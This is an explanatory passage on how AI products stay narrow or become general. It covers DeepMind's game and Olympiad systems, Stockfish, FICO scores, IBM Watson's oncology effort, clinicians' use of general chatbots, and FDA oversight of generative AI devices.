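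A general-purpose model had replaced the bank's old question-answering system. In 2024 the bank extended the product with a tool that takes notes in client meetings and drafts the follow-up email. This required speech recognition, the client's consent and a link to the bank's records. The adviser still checks the email before sending it. Neither system replaced the bank's risk models, which, unlike generative AI, fall under SR 26-2.

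### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs are often the first example people give of narrow AI becoming general. Each new program used a more general training method, but engineers still trained a separate network for each game.

| Program | Games | What engineers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Go | Trained on human games, using board features that people had chosen |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Go | Removed the human games and most of the chosen features |
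| AlphaZero, 2017 | Go, chess, shogi | Removed tricks that relied on the symmetry of Go, allowed for draws, and wrote new encodings of the board and moves |
| MuZero, 2019 | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games | Replaced the rules used for planning with a model learned from play |

AlphaZero needed the rules in order to plan. To consider a chess move, it asked a program written by engineers what the board would look like afterwards. DeepMind designed MuZero to plan without such a program, so it learned three functions instead:

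*s*₀ = *h*(recent observations)

(*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

(*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what is on the screen or board into an internal state. The second takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state. The third suggests promising actions and estimates the value of the position. MuZero can plan several moves ahead inside its own model by applying the second function repeatedly. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, values and actions match those from actual play and search. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a picture of the board, as long as it supports good predictions.

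MuZero was a gain in generality because engineers could apply one method to games with very different rules and goals. But a MuZero network trained on chess can't play Go. People disagree about whether to call MuZero general-purpose because some mean the method and others mean a trained copy.

MuZero's first commercial use was outside games, in video compression. In 2022 DeepMind reported that a version of it had reduced the data needed for a set of YouTube videos by 4% on average, at the same quality, by choosing how strongly to compress each frame. To apply the method to this task, engineers had to express the problem as a game, with the compression settings as moves and a score that rewarded both quality and small size, and then train a new network.

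### From specialised Olympiad systems to Gemini

In July 2024 two specialised DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

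A year later, an advanced version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think solved five of six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the competition's time limit. A general-purpose model had replaced a combination of specialized systems at the same kind of contest. The problems differ from year to year, so the scores don't measure progress precisely, but the newer system clearly no longer needed the translation step.

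DeepMind had still prepared Gemini, a general model, for the Olympiad. Engineers trained it further on theorem proving and multi-step reasoning, let it explore several solutions in parallel, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. Gemini already had broad abilities from pre-training, and this work improved one of them. AlphaProof did not grow into Gemini, although lessons from one project may have helped with the other.

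### Products that stayed narrow

Stockfish, the chess engine, has become much stronger without becoming broader. For years its developers wrote and tuned the rules it used to judge positions. In 2020 they added a small neural network, using a design first made for shogi, and in 2023 they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation. The program still returns only chess moves. To make a separate version for chess variants and related games, other programmers had to supply the rules and train new networks. Chess players have no reason to want an engine that does other tasks, so Stockfish's developers have little reason to broaden it.

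Credit scores have stayed narrow for similar reasons. The American company FICO introduced its general credit score in 1989, and the current version still turns a person's credit record into a number, usually between 300 and 850. A 2020 version considers how balances have changed over about two years, while earlier versions relied mostly on the latest figures. Landlords and insurers have found new uses for credit data, but the score has not gained any new ability as a result. Lenders also value its narrowness because they have to explain refusals and compare today's applicants with those of ten years ago.

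IBM tried hard to extend Watson, a narrow system, and failed. Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of text and ranking possible answers. IBM then adapted it to recommend cancer treatments, working with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Unlike a quiz question, which has one short answer that somebody has written down, a treatment decision depends on an untidy medical record, evidence that may conflict, and what the patient can tolerate.

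The New York doctors trained the cancer product largely on patients they had made up. According to internal documents reported by the health news site STAT in 2018, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The documents also recorded "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Each additional cancer needed its own cases and experts, so success in one did little to reduce the work for the next.

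Watson's agreement with local doctors varied between countries. At a hospital in India, its suggestions matched those of the local specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, while a Korean study of colon cancer found agreement in only about half. Neither study measured whether patients lived longer, and some differences reflected local guidelines and insurance rather than mistakes. Still, a product that recommends treatments a hospital does not use gives its doctors little help.

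A separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost $62 million and ended before the software was used in routine care. The hospital had changed its electronic records system during the project, and the software did not work with the new one. IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

Watson's failure drew attention because Watson was famous, but most failures leave much less evidence. Suppose 100 companies try to extend a medical product and 20 succeed. The 20 will issue press releases and appear on the FDA's list, while the FDA does not normally publish unsuccessful 510(k) applications. Someone who studied only the announcements would conclude that extension nearly always works. Even on the list, Aidoc is unusual because most makers have a single device, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. An authorisation also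 doesn't mean that hospitals bought the product or kept using it. Histories of Aidoc, Waymo and DeepMind are therefore good evidence of how widening can happen, but weak evidence of how often attempts succeed.

### General-purpose tools in the clinic

Some doctors began using general-purpose models that had not been turned into medical devices. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners, 20% said they had used generative AI in their clinical work, most often ChatGPT. Of those who described their use, 28% had asked it for possible diagnoses. The respondents belonged to an online network for doctors, so they may have been keener on technology than other general practitioners.

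The American Medical Association found that 66% of 1,183 physicians used some kind of AI in their practice in late 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Its question was much broader and included software for notes and billing, which need not be a medical device. Only 12% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis. Both surveys are now old for a fast-moving subject. Language models appear to have spread much further since, as 950,000 American clinicians had used OpenEvidence by June 2026, although one look-up is enough to count as a user.

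Patients use these tools too. Steptoe notes that, by OpenAI's figures from October 2025, more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, while the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health. Whether device law applies to a product depends largely on the use its maker offers it for, regardless of what the model can discuss.

As a result, the underlying models can do more than regulators have approved. The maker of an authorised product can limit the model to its approved uses. A radiologist can't ask Aidoc's alert for a second opinion on a brain tumour, for example, because the software has no place to type the question. But a doctor can type such a question into a general-purpose chatbot and may get a useful answer, even though no regulator has examined that use.

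Some medical uses of language models may not need authorisation. William Lotter, who helped develop the taxonomy of 1,016 authorisations, told AuntMinnie that under FDA guidance from 2026, some risk predictions that the agency would previously have treated as devices may go unregulated (AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). A model would still need authorisation to read a scan, but it might not need it to suggest a next step from the written report.

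The FDA is also testing supervision after release. In its TEMPO pilot, the agency intends not to enforce premarket authorisation requirements for selected products used in a Medicare programme for chronic illness. In return, companies must collect and report data on how their products perform, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. MedTech Dive reports that one of the first four companies, Limbic, will offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. The pilot could show how a language model behaves with real patients, which a test on stored questions can't, but those patients will use it before the FDA has reviewed it in the usual way.

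In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It received hundreds and has yet to set a policy (Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Organisations representing doctors and hospitals want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that they are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for a product like UpDoc, whose maker chose the task and can test the product on it. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the doctor chooses the task and the developer may never learn what it was.
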